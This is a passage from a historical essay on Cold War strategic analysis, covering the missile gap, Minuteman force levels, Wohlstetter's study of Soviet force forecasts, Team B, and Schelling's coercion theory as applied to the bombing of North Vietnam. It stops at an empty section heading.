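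Some RAND analysts did change their minds about the Soviet Union later in the decade. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* describes how James Schlesinger, a future Defense Secretary, and his colleague Andrew Marshall stopped treating the Soviet government as a single calculating opponent and came to see it as rival services and ministries that competed for money and responded slowly to American actions. Schlesinger called the theory that each side promptly matches the other's weapons "half-baked". He and Marshall used their new view to look for an advantage, which was not the change Ellsberg wanted. For example, the United States could buy weapons that would push the Soviets into spending heavily on air defence.

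### The Gilpatric speech

Kennedy's officials had decided months before September that the United States was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and McNamara considered the missile gap "a hundred and 80 degrees off". They could reach this view while the agencies still expected dozens of Soviet ICBMs because they were comparing the numbers, explosive power and reliability of the two sides' weapons. McNamara shared this view with reporters at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House.

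On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave a speech on the subject to the Business Council, a group of company heads, in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he recalled that the White House and McNamara's office had each written parts of it, the Secretary of State had made changes and Kennedy had read it in advance. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, and that the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviets could launch in that attack. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* also quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, which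 hinted at satellites without mentioning them.

Gilpatric said the administration wanted the speech to warn Khrushchev, who was threatening Western access to Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces. He thought it helped with the allies because his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers went more easily afterwards.

The speech's effect on Khrushchev is disputed. Drawing on Ellsberg, Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* that it humiliated him. It came during a Communist Party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a German peace treaty. Belfield treats the 30 October test of the largest bomb ever exploded as part of the immediate Soviet response, and thinks the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

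The bomb test is poor evidence for this. Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, in the same address to the congress in which he dropped the deadline, so he cannot have ordered it in reply to Gilpatric. The link with Cuba is more plausible, since a leader who can no longer bluff about long-range missiles has a reason to move shorter-range ones closer. But according to The Moscow Times' *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev's stated reasons were to give the Americans a taste of their own medicine and to prevent another invasion of Cuba. The first reason referred to the American missiles in Europe, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that the myth of the missile gap had helped bring about their deployment. If so, the false alarm contributed at least as much to the crisis as Gilpatric's speech did.

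### Why the United States built 1,000 Minutemen

In the speech announcing American superiority, Gilpatric also said the government was speeding up deliveries of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, and expanding Minuteman production capacity. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits better intelligence with allowing policymakers "to shift gears", but they hardly did so on missile numbers.

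Belfield claims that fear of the missile gap prompted a "sprint" and may have brought the American missile force forward by around five years. The dates do not fit so large an effect. Eisenhower gave the ICBM top priority in 1955, and the Navy began Polaris in 1956, before Sputnik and the first alarming missile estimate. The first American ICBM was operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty, according to the Arms Control Association. Belfield bases the five years on when the Soviets began their own build-up, which is not evidence of what the Americans would have done without fear of the gap. That fear could still have made the force larger or made it grow faster.

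The planned totals grew in stages.

| Plan | Minutemen | Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's last budget, January 1961 | about 540 | 304 |
| Kennedy's revision, March 1961 | 600 | 464 |
| McNamara's plan for 1967, September 1961 | 1,000 | 656 |
| Air Force and Navy requests for 1967 | 2,600 | 720 |
| Force actually built | 1,000 | 656 |

The two rows of figures for 1967 come from McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after 23 September 1961, within days of the estimate that ended the missile gap scare. Eisenhower had planned more than half of the Minutemen. His total is only a rough guide to what would have happened without the scare, because Sputnik had influenced his plans too and he might have added more if he had stayed in office.

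Kennedy's first additions were partly a response to the missile gap. Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, writes that Kennedy and McNamara took office looking for a quick way to repair it. They relied on RAND's work on bomber vulnerability and chose to speed up Polaris. That spring, however, they added only about 60 Minutemen to the plan. McNamara added the other 400 in his September plan, after he knew that the Soviets were behind.

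McNamara justified them in his memorandum. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, about twice the agencies' new figure, and expected it to reach 200 to 400 by mid-1964. The Air Force expected about 850. McNamara planned for 849 American ICBMs by then (135 Atlas, 114 Titan and 600 Minutemen), and he assured Kennedy that this would equal the Soviet force even if the Air Force was right. He also enlarged the capacity to build Minutemen as a "hedge" in case the Soviets exceeded even the Air Force's forecast. The Soviets had roughly 200 ICBMs in 1964 and 1965.

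McNamara's list of targets worked in a similar way. For 1967 he counted between 1,350 and 2,200 aim points. Of these, 800 were cities, bomber bases, other airfields, air defences, nuclear plants and naval bases, which would have been on the list even if the Soviet Union had never built an ICBM. The rest were missile sites, including between 400 and 1,100 protected ICBM sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were protecting any of their missiles. Disproving the missile gap could not shrink the list by much, because most of the missile sites on it were forecasts.

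The forecast was not foolish, since the Soviets had about 570 ICBMs by mid-1967. But McNamara also told Kennedy that the Soviet total depended on choices not yet made, "which will be influenced by our own decisions". If the American build-up helped to persuade the Soviets to build, their later missiles are not evidence that the Americans were right to start. Ellsberg believes that Khrushchev, who wanted to cut military spending, would very likely have agreed to keep both forces small. Nobody tested this, because officials assumed that the Soviets would not negotiate seriously.

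McNamara recommended a smaller force than the services wanted. He rejected one large enough for a disarming first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race. He told Kennedy that the services' requests would cost about $10 billion more than his own proposal over five years and destroy few extra targets. In his middle case for 1965, either force would destroy 80 percent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The services had a better argument in his pessimistic case for 1967, in which their force would destroy 99 percent of the bomber bases and his would destroy 81 percent.

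Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, the standard study of how the government settled on its totals, finds that bargaining between McNamara, the Air Force and Congress explains the number of Minutemen better than any calculation of need. The participants' memories support this. Gilpatric said that the Air Force first talked of several thousand Minutemen and then asked for two thousand, and that months of argument brought the figure down to one thousand. The Air Force feared that Polaris was putting the Navy ahead. When Arthur Goldberg, the Secretary of Labor, visited the missile sites to settle strikes, Air Force officers lobbied him so effectively that he went straight to Kennedy to say that McNamara was wrong.

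Ellsberg said that McNamara could not justify more than about 400 Minutemen but expected to be impeached if he asked for fewer than 1,000. According to Ellsberg, McNamara had 1,000 in mind from the start and hid this from the Air Force. The memorandum neither confirms nor refutes this account. It allowed for 1,200 Minutemen by 1969, including 100 mobile ones, and McNamara might have written that whether he was still undecided or was hiding his aim.

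The false missile gap was therefore one cause among several. It sped up Polaris in early 1961, and it had helped to create a Congress that saw a small missile force as negligent. The largest addition came after the correction and resulted from forecasts, the target list and the fight with the Air Force. RAND's analysts contributed the argument that bombers were vulnerable, but in the fight over the number of missiles, those McNamara had hired were working for him as he held that number down.

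### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

By the late 1960s many critics of the arms race believed that American officials regularly overestimated Soviet forces, as they had in the missile gap, built too much in response, and so drove the Soviets to build more. Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) tested the first of these claims. He went through the Defense Secretaries' annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972, known as Posture Statements, and collected all 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. Most gave a range, so he compared the bottom, middle and top of each range with what the Soviets had deployed.

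In 51 cases, the bottom of the range never exceeded the actual number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the top reached it only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the actual total and 33% of the actual increase.

An invented example shows how the two ratios can differ for the same forecast. Suppose that the Soviets have 600 missiles, an official predicts that they will have 800 in five years, and they build up to 1,200. The official predicted 0.67 of the total (800 out of 1,200) but only 0.33 of the increase (200 out of 600). The second ratio is the better test of judgment, because the 600 existing missiles took no skill to predict. When Wohlstetter calculated it, he also counted launchers under construction as existing ones, since American photographs showed them.

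The first of these forecasts was quite good. In February 1962 McNamara predicted between 350 and 650 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1967, and the real figure was about 570. The later forecasts were worse, although the photographs kept improving. Wohlstetter blamed this partly on embarrassment over the missile gap, which had pushed officials towards the opposite mistake. He also blamed many Americans' belief that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and their assumption that Soviet leaders thought so too. In April 1965 McNamara told an interviewer that there was "no indication" that the Soviets were seeking a force as large as the American one, but within a few years theirs was larger.

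In the 1950s the estimators had made the opposite mistake, assuming that the Soviets wanted a first-strike force. In both periods they relied on their beliefs about Soviet aims to estimate what the photographs could not show.

Wohlstetter's choice of starting date helped his case. By beginning in 1962 he left out both the bomber gap and the missile gap, and a record that starts just after a large error in one direction will tend to catch the overcorrection. He replied that the missile gap had lasted only about three years, and that even then the Americans had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by enough to roughly offset their overestimate of ICBMs. Ten years of low forecasts refute the idea that officials always or nearly always guessed high, but don't show that they usually guessed low. The 51 predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because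 they overlap. One wrong belief about Soviet plans, repeated every winter, would make dozens of them wrong.

Wohlstetter preferred the Posture Statements to the intelligence estimates because their predictions were precise, because McNamara had said that their top figures were higher than any in the national estimates, and because officials used them to defend their budgets. Those are good reasons to use them to study what drove American decisions. But McNamara was resisting the Air Force for most of this period, and low forecasts suited him. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two critics of the arms race whose reply appeared alongside Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, argued that secret forecasts were only part of the official view. Officials could make a small threat look large to the public by choosing what to disclose, whatever the secret figures were.

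Halperin and Stone's strongest objection was that he had counted only launchers and bombers. A missile force also depends on accuracy and on the number of warheads each missile carries, and officials had overestimated the Soviets on these measures. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned that the Soviets might have missiles with several separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, by mid-1971, but the Soviets were still testing them in 1974. Officials had also expected Soviet missile defences around the major cities by the early 1970s, but the Soviets built them only around Moscow.

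Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was friendly to Wohlstetter's argument, recalled a forecast of some 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The Soviets deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States put MIRVs on its missiles partly to get through the defences it expected. By the mid-1970s its ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), and the Soviets, who had first deployed MIRVs in 1974, were adding about 500 warheads a year. Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable and that the Soviets gave up on a larger system because American MIRVs would have beaten it, which would mean the forecast failed partly because the Americans acted on it.

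Halperin and Stone also complained that Wohlstetter was attacking a belief in "invariable" overestimation that hardly anyone held. They thought Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a new weapon, then too quick to assume that they would mass-produce it, and then surprised at how long production went on. Their summary fits the evidence better than Wohlstetter's or the one he attacked.

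Wohlstetter also argued that, whatever the count, a government that overestimates a threat need not build more in response. McNamara, for example, decided against a large missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it. Wohlstetter added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen by almost two-thirds since the late 1950s, which would be unusual in an arms race. But a falling budget could still buy a growing missile force, because missiles were cheap. McNamara had calculated in 1961 that 250 Minutemen cost the same as a single wing of B-52 bombers with its tankers and missiles.

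Joseph Alsop, the columnist who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", thought the whole discussion missed the point. He wrote that about 30 percent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, so by doing nothing Eisenhower had taken a 30 percent chance of national destruction, when people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Alsop was right that the two kinds of error can do very unequal harm. But the share of analysts who fear a gap is not the probability that one exists, let alone the probability that the Soviets would have used it to attack. Unlike fire insurance, new missiles may also increase the danger they are meant to protect against, by frightening the other side into building its own.

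### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles encouraged people who already thought the CIA was complacent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House, wanted outsiders to check the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, rejected the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976. Three outside panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the panel on objectives.

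Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel. Its members included Thomas Wolfe of RAND, the political scientist William Van Cleave and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Among its advisers were Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither Report in 1957, and Paul Wolfowitz, a former student of Wohlstetter's. The organisers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. That was a reasonable way to test whether the estimates were too low, but nobody appointed a panel to argue that they were too high.

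Not everyone in Washington drew that lesson. At a hearing on Soviet civil defence in the same U.S. Congress, a speaker complained that he had heard for years about "gaps that never materialized or proved unimportant". His committee had just published the Gaither Report as a warning.

Team B reviewed the CIA analysts' past estimates and wrote an alternative using the same secret evidence. It accused the analysts of relying too much on photographs and intercepted signals, which show what weapons can do, and too little on Soviet doctrine and history, which suggest what they are for. It also accused them of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The second criticism was fair, and Wohlstetter had documented an example of this mistake. But the same assumption can make an estimate either too high or too low. The Strategy Bridge essay attributes the bomber gap to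 it, because analysts in the 1950s assumed that the Soviets would copy the American bomber fleet.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and it interpreted the evidence about particular weapons accordingly. It predicted that the Soviets might have 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret, which they had not. Strategic Air Command officers had reasoned the same way when they suggested that the Soviets might be hiding ICBMs in monasteries.

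Later assessments also cast doubt on the broader picture of a Soviet Union racing ahead. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, the year Team B wrote its report. Many Americans in the late 1970s feared a "window of vulnerability", a period when accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Podvig argues that this window never existed.

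Team B did better on the Soviets' stated aims. The Strategy Bridge essay quotes Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general who planned for nuclear war, as saying that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority". He said this after the Cold War, when American researchers interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. The researchers concluded, however, that the United States had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained the Soviet leadership.

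## Bargaining theory and the bombing of North Vietnam, 1964 to 1968

Thomas Schelling's theory of bargaining came closer to a real test than the strategists' theories of nuclear war did. In March 1965 the United States began Operation Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against communist North Vietnam, which was supporting the Viet Cong insurgency against the American-backed government of South Vietnam. American officials hoped that raising the pressure in steps would lead North Vietnam's leaders in Hanoi to call off the insurgency to avoid worse. The campaign lasted until the end of October 1968, but Hanoi did not call off the insurgency.

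### Schelling's theory

Schelling set out his theory most fully in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force when it seizes a town or destroys an enemy unit, which it can do without the enemy's agreement. A government uses coercion when it threatens to hurt an enemy unless he does what it wants. For the threat to work, the government has to know what the enemy values, and the enemy has to know how to avoid the harm. Schelling called coercion "vicious diplomacy". He thought the power to hurt worked best when held in reserve, because a victim gives in to escape harm still to come.

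In the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling contrasted deterrence with compellence, which means making an opponent act or stop what he is already doing. In his example of deterrence, a driver who parks across a road can wait, because anyone who wants to get past has to choose to hit him. Compellence is like trying to make a parked car move by racing towards it, which requires the driver to convince the car's owner that it is too late to stop.

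Compellence is therefore more demanding. The government usually has to start doing harm and keep it up until the opponent gives way, so it must choose a campaign that it can itself bear for that long. It needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that the opponent can ignore it. It also has to explain what it wants, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far the opponent must go.

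The opponent also needs a reason to believe that the harm will stop if he complies. A guard who threatens to shoot anyone who takes another step shows his good faith by holding his fire while no one moves. An army that demands a retreat of one mile can't easily prove that it won't then demand another. Schelling complained that governments put too much effort into communicating their threats and too little into communicating what would satisfy them.

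He regarded military action as one way of communicating. In August 1964, after reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval installations. He described this raid as a message that Hanoi and the Chinese would receive "with high fidelity", as quoted in Delmar's critical review, *The Big Fist*. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that few officers see killing and dying as just a form of communication.

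Schelling did not set out a theory of gradual escalation under that name. In the thesis *Airpower and Gradual Escalation*, Huggins (2000), an Air Force intelligence officer who corresponded with Schelling, derives one from his description of the ideal compellent action, which does little harm if the opponent complies and great harm if he doesn't. The derivation is only partly convincing. Schelling's ideal action was also one that the coercer could not stop and that ended automatically when the opponent complied, but Hanoi knew that Washington could stop a bombing campaign whenever it liked. Other passages support Huggins better, such as Schelling's observation that landlords get rid of tenants more safely by turning off the water and electricity than by throwing them out.

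### When a threat should work

Schelling also wrote that a threat succeeds only if the opponent dislikes the demand less than the threatened harm, even after counting the prestige and self-respect he would lose by giving in. As a formula, he gives in if H > V + S, where H is the further harm he can avoid by complying, V is the value to him of what he would give up, and S is the harm to his prestige and self-respect. Harm he has already suffered does not count toward H, because he can't undo it by giving in.

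An invented example shows why small steps can fail. Suppose Hanoi values winning the South at 100 points and thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning if it fights on. It would then lose 60 points by giving up and another 10 by submitting in public, so it would give in only to avoid more than 70 points of further harm. Everything the Americans can bomb is worth 50 points, and each step of their campaign destroys 5.

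| Case | V | S | H | Hanoi's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, and Hanoi expects four more | 60 | 10 | 20 | fights on |
| Threat to destroy every target at once | 60 | 10 | 50 | fights on |
| Same threat, but Hanoi values its goal at only 20 | 12 | 10 | 50 | gives in |
| Same threat, but Hanoi's chance of winning falls to 30 percent | 30 | 10 | 50 | gives in |

Small steps weaken the threat in two ways. Hanoi may take a cautious start as a sign that the Americans will stop early, and so expect less damage than the Americans could do. The Americans also use up part of the threat at each step. After six steps they have destroyed 30 points' worth of targets and can threaten only 20 more. But on these numbers a sudden attack fails too, because Hanoi would rather lose everything the Americans can bomb than give up the South. The Americans can succeed only if they demand something Hanoi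 values less or make Hanoi less likely to win.

### From Cuba to the "slow squeeze"

According to Huggins, McNamara learned from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that Washington should keep tight control over any use of force in a crisis, and that raising the pressure slowly was a way to limit the danger and communicate with the opponent. Kennedy had begun with a naval blockade instead of an air attack, and Khrushchev had agreed within days to withdraw the Soviet missiles.

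The Cuban missile crisis was a poor guide to Vietnam, for reasons Schelling himself gave in 1966. In Cuba the Americans knew exactly what they wanted, and the Soviets could do it quickly. In Vietnam the Americans may not have known how much control Hanoi had over the Viet Cong, or which kinds of northern help mattered most. Kennedy had also given Khrushchev something in return, a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Schelling mentioned such a bargain only as a widespread suspicion, but McNamara had known about the promise during the crisis.

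Schelling's main link to the planning of the war was John McNaughton, a former Harvard law professor who became an assistant secretary of defense and handled Vietnam for McNamara. The two had been friends since they worked on the Marshall Plan. Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, writes that Schelling advised McNaughton on the direction of the war, especially on Rolling Thunder, but that the full extent of his involvement is unclear.

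Kaplan describes one of their conversations, in which McNaughton wanted to know what the United States could ask Hanoi to stop doing. Hanoi had to be willing to stop it and unable to simply resume it once the bombing ended, and the Americans had to be able to see that it had stopped. The two men talked for more than an hour and found no answer. Schelling advised that any bombing should last no more than three weeks, because it would either work by then or never work. Echevarria notes that Schelling's biographer, Robert Dodge, vigorously disputes Kaplan's account of Schelling's role. But Schelling raised the same difficulty in his book, writing that a government could not usefully bomb North Vietnam for six weeks and stop when the Viet Cong had been quiet for six months.

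Walt Rostow, another economist, did more to promote the bombing. Formerly of MIT, he directed the State Department's policy planning council. *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, an account by Ford, a CIA officer who took part in the debates, describes a memorandum that Rostow sent to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in early 1964. Rostow argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, restrain the Viet Cong, because Ho was "no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose".

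Robert Johnson, a member of Rostow's own staff, led a group of officials from State, Defense and the CIA that studied this idea for about two weeks and concluded that it would not work. They thought Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, so it would endure the bombing and send more help to the South. In Schelling's terms, they thought V was larger than H. They also warned that the United States should decide in advance how far it would go, since it might have trouble getting out gracefully. According to Ford, their report had no effect.

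In November 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed another group, under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Bundy had drafted a 42-page paper on Vietnam the month before, after discussions with McNaughton, and that its five options included "systematic military pressures" against the North. Bundy's group considered reprisal raids, a "fast squeeze" of sudden, intensive bombing, and a "slow squeeze" of graduated air strikes. Its intelligence panel was sceptical about all of them. Most North Vietnamese lived in villages that largely supported themselves, so wrecking the country's industry would not change their daily lives much. The panel thought that Hanoi's leaders were nervous about losing what they had rebuilt since the 1950s but would probably accept some damage in a test of wills. The intelligence agencies later commented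 on the slow squeeze and judged that Hanoi would most likely hold firm.

Some of the planners doubted that the bombing would work but favoured it anyway. In *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion, the historian and retired general H. R. McMaster described McNaughton's view that the United States should act like a good doctor, so that even if the patient died, other countries would see that it had done its best. In February 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, William's brother, recommended sustained reprisal. He put its chance of success between 25 and 75 percent and argued that it would be worthwhile even if it failed. A government can go ahead with a campaign that aims partly to impress allies and voters even when nobody expects the enemy to give in.

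### The SIGMA war games

Officials had also acted out the bombing in war games before they ordered it. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran SIGMA, a series of political war games about Southeast Asia. Teams played the governments involved and sent written moves to a control team, which decided what happened and issued the next situation. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers the game of 6 to 9 April 1964, in which three teams of about 15 people played the American side, the North Vietnamese side and China.

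Ford, who was present, writes that the game ended without a decision. The American team had bombed the North heavily, and the North was still increasing its pressure on the South. The Americans had to choose between widening the war, which risked bringing in China, and backing down, which would hurt their prestige. General Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, was furious and claimed that someone had rigged the game. Two CIA officers who took part wrote to their director that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, so cutting off northern support would not ensure victory.

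More senior officials played a second game in September. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that the team playing North Vietnam, headed by General Earle Wheeler, answered the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

Some of the forecasts were remarkably close. A SIGMA game had American Marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and they arrived on 8 March. Hoover Institution (2024) adds that the games pointed to large protests at home and a need for as many as 500,000 American troops, a number the United States reached by the end of 1967. The accuracy of the dates is weaker evidence of foresight because the people playing the United States included officials who were planning its next moves. The response of the North Vietnamese teams was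 more useful, since American officials with good reason to want the plan to work tried to think like its target and saw no reason to give in.

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the games made two senior officials less confident in bombing: John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, and George Ball, the under secretary of state. Ball asked Rusk that year why they were considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that these did not work. LeMay, McGeorge Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games. McNamara objected that they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

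President Johnson may never have learned the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara. Robert Johnson, whose group's work Kempster describes as part of the same study, believed that the President had probably read the findings. He thought officials might have read them and gone ahead because they would not accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to an early communist takeover, and his group had been unable to suggest another strategy that would prevent one.

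### The campaign

Clodfelter (2015), a historian of the air war, describes a plan very close to Rostow's argument. The bombing would move gradually north until it threatened the industry around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. Planners assumed that Ho was a rational man who prized that industry and would therefore stop supporting the Viet Cong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to hit harder and sooner, and had drawn up a list of 94 targets. Johnson and his civilian advisers instead approved targets a few at a time, often at Tuesday lunches.

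Johnson had reasons for moving slowly that did not depend on bargaining theory. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution audience that Johnson wanted to keep Vietnam out of the newspapers until after the November 1964 election. McMaster added that in 1965 Johnson wanted to protect his social legislation. Johnson also had to consider China, which had sent troops into the Korean War in 1950. Ball warned him in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China.

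Rolling Thunder grew quickly all the same. American aircraft flew about 55,000 sorties against the North in 1965 and 148,000 in 1966, and the weight of bombs rose from 33,000 to 128,000 tons. They attacked the main fuel depots in the summer of 1966 and power stations and a steelworks in 1967. By the end they had dropped more than 600,000 tons. The ground war grew too. In the fifth month of the bombing, Johnson was close to deciding to raise American troop strength in the South from 70,000 to more than 200,000, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. The chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* records that Ball urged him on 1 July 1965 to cut his losses and negotiate.

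The Americans paused the bombing several times to give Hanoi a chance to respond. The first long pause ran from 13 to 18 May 1965. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper 2017) retells the account of Townsend Hoopes, a Defense Department official, in which Rusk afterwards compared the pause to a telephone call that nobody in Hanoi had picked up. Hoopes remarked that Rusk did not explain why the Americans had not let the telephone ring a little longer.

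The United States paused the bombing for 37 days beginning at Christmas 1965, but Hanoi had reason to distrust such gestures. Bundy's *Draft Paper by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* said one purpose of a pause was to make the bombing "more psychologically damaging and effective" when it resumed. He expected a greater chance of escalation if Hanoi did not respond. Schelling had written that a threat needs a believable promise to stop, and a pause that also prepares for heavier bombing makes that promise harder to believe.

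The bombing hurt North Vietnam but did not coerce it. Biles's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* compared the government's own studies of the air war with policymakers' five main goals and found that the bombing had achieved only one, to do North Vietnam serious harm. It had not stopped supplies from reaching the South, broken Hanoi's will or forced it to negotiate an end to the war. According to The New York Times, which published the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the government judged the bombing militarily ineffective within months. In 1966 the Jason group, a panel of outside scientists who advised the Pentagon, found no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at the level of the time. Johnson limited the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam in March 1968 and ended it that autumn.

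### Pape's test, and Hanoi's account

The political scientist Robert Pape compared rival theories of coercion in *Bombing to Win* (1996), using 33 air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War. In a punishment strategy, the attacker hurts civilians until their government gives in. In a risk strategy, which Pape took from Schelling, the attacker raises the damage in steps and threatens further damage. In a denial strategy, the attacker destroys the opponent's means of winning on the battlefield. Pape found that denial sometimes worked and that the other two rarely did.

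Pape compares two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. During Rolling Thunder, the Americans first made gradual threats to industry, then attacked supply lines, and then attacked the industry itself. All three approaches failed. Pape argues that this was because the Viet Cong and their northern allies were fighting mostly as guerrillas and needed few supplies from outside. One estimate for 1967 was 34 tons a day, which fourteen small trucks could carry. In 1972, however, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition. American bombing helped to stop the invasion, and Hanoi signed a peace agreement the following January.

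The comparison fits the last row of the table, where Hanoi gives in because it is less likely to win. But President Richard Nixon was also asking for much less by then. The agreement let northern troops stay in the South while the Americans left, so Hanoi gave up little that it valued. Pape's comparison cannot separate the effect of the bombing from that of the easier terms. It is still evidence against the Joint Chiefs' belief that heavier bombing would have succeeded in 1965, because the guerrillas would still have needed very few trucks.

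Huggins offers some evidence for the gradual approach. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia in steps, and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. Huggins suggests that other mistakes and the circumstances of the Cold War may have doomed Rolling Thunder. This is possible, but Echevarria points out that nobody is sure why Milosevic gave in, so the case is weak evidence that gradual bombing works.

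In 1997 McNamara met former North Vietnamese officials in Hanoi to compare what each side had thought during the war. The discussions, which he published in *Argument Without End* (1999), show how badly the signalling had gone. In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku while McGeorge Bundy was visiting South Vietnam. The Americans took the attack as a deliberate challenge from Hanoi and bombed the North in reply. A Vietnamese general, Dang Vu Hiep, told McNamara's group that local troops had chosen the target and time themselves. Other officials said that Hanoi could not negotiate under bombing without seeming to surrender, and that the bombing had united the population.

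These officials were speaking thirty years later and had reason to protect a national story of unity. Still, Schelling had foreseen the problem of seeming to surrender. He wrote in 1966 that the mere act of bombing the North had made doing anything the Americans wanted more damaging for its leaders. S in the formula represents this damage, and the Americans increased it every time they bombed.

### RAND's interviews with prisoners

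RAND had little expertise in guerrilla war when it sent its first team to interview Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. Mai Elliott, who worked on the project and later wrote its history, told the Hoover Institution audience that McNamara had wanted to know what made the Viet Cong "tick". After about 145 interviews, the team concluded that the Viet Cong were a formidable enemy, disciplined and highly motivated, who believed they were fighting a new foreign occupier and an unjust government. When the researchers briefed McNaughton, he replied that if they were right, the United States was on the wrong side. By then Congress had authorised the use of force, and the findings did not change the policy.

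Leon Gouré, another RAND analyst, then took over the project and instead asked the prisoners how American operations, especially air power, were affecting the Viet Cong in the South. He reported that air power was killing Viet Cong, hampering their movements and weakening their morale. The Air Force, RAND's main sponsor, welcomed these conclusions, and officials in Washington and Saigon often asked Gouré for briefings.

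RAND brought in Konrad Kellen, who read the same interviews and came to the opposite view from Gouré. His best-known example was a captured officer who said that the Viet Cong could not win and, later in the same interview, that the Americans could not win either. Gouré's approach would treat the first answer as a sign of collapsing morale. Kellen concluded from both answers that the officer was not thinking about victory and would go on fighting regardless. Gladwell's podcast *Saigon, 1965* includes a recording in which Kellen calls Gouré "extremely partisan" in favour of South Vietnam.

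Both men relied on interviews with defectors, who had already given up, and prisoners, who had reason to tell their captors what they wanted to hear. The interviews probably made the Viet Cong look weaker than they were, so findings of Viet Cong strength deserve more trust than findings of weakness. Gouré also started by asking about damage, which made him likely to find some. People under heavy bombing will describe fear and hardship, but they may still keep fighting.

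People at RAND were on both sides of the dispute. The Online Archive of California lists a February 1966 report on the project by Gouré, Anthony Russo and D. Scott, and Russo later helped Ellsberg copy the Pentagon Papers. RAND researchers also found that bombing in the countryside was pushing villagers and the Viet Cong closer together. According to the Hoover Institution, they gave this conclusion to White House officials, who ignored it. The government listened instead to the encouragement it had received from RAND.

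### Was Schelling to blame?

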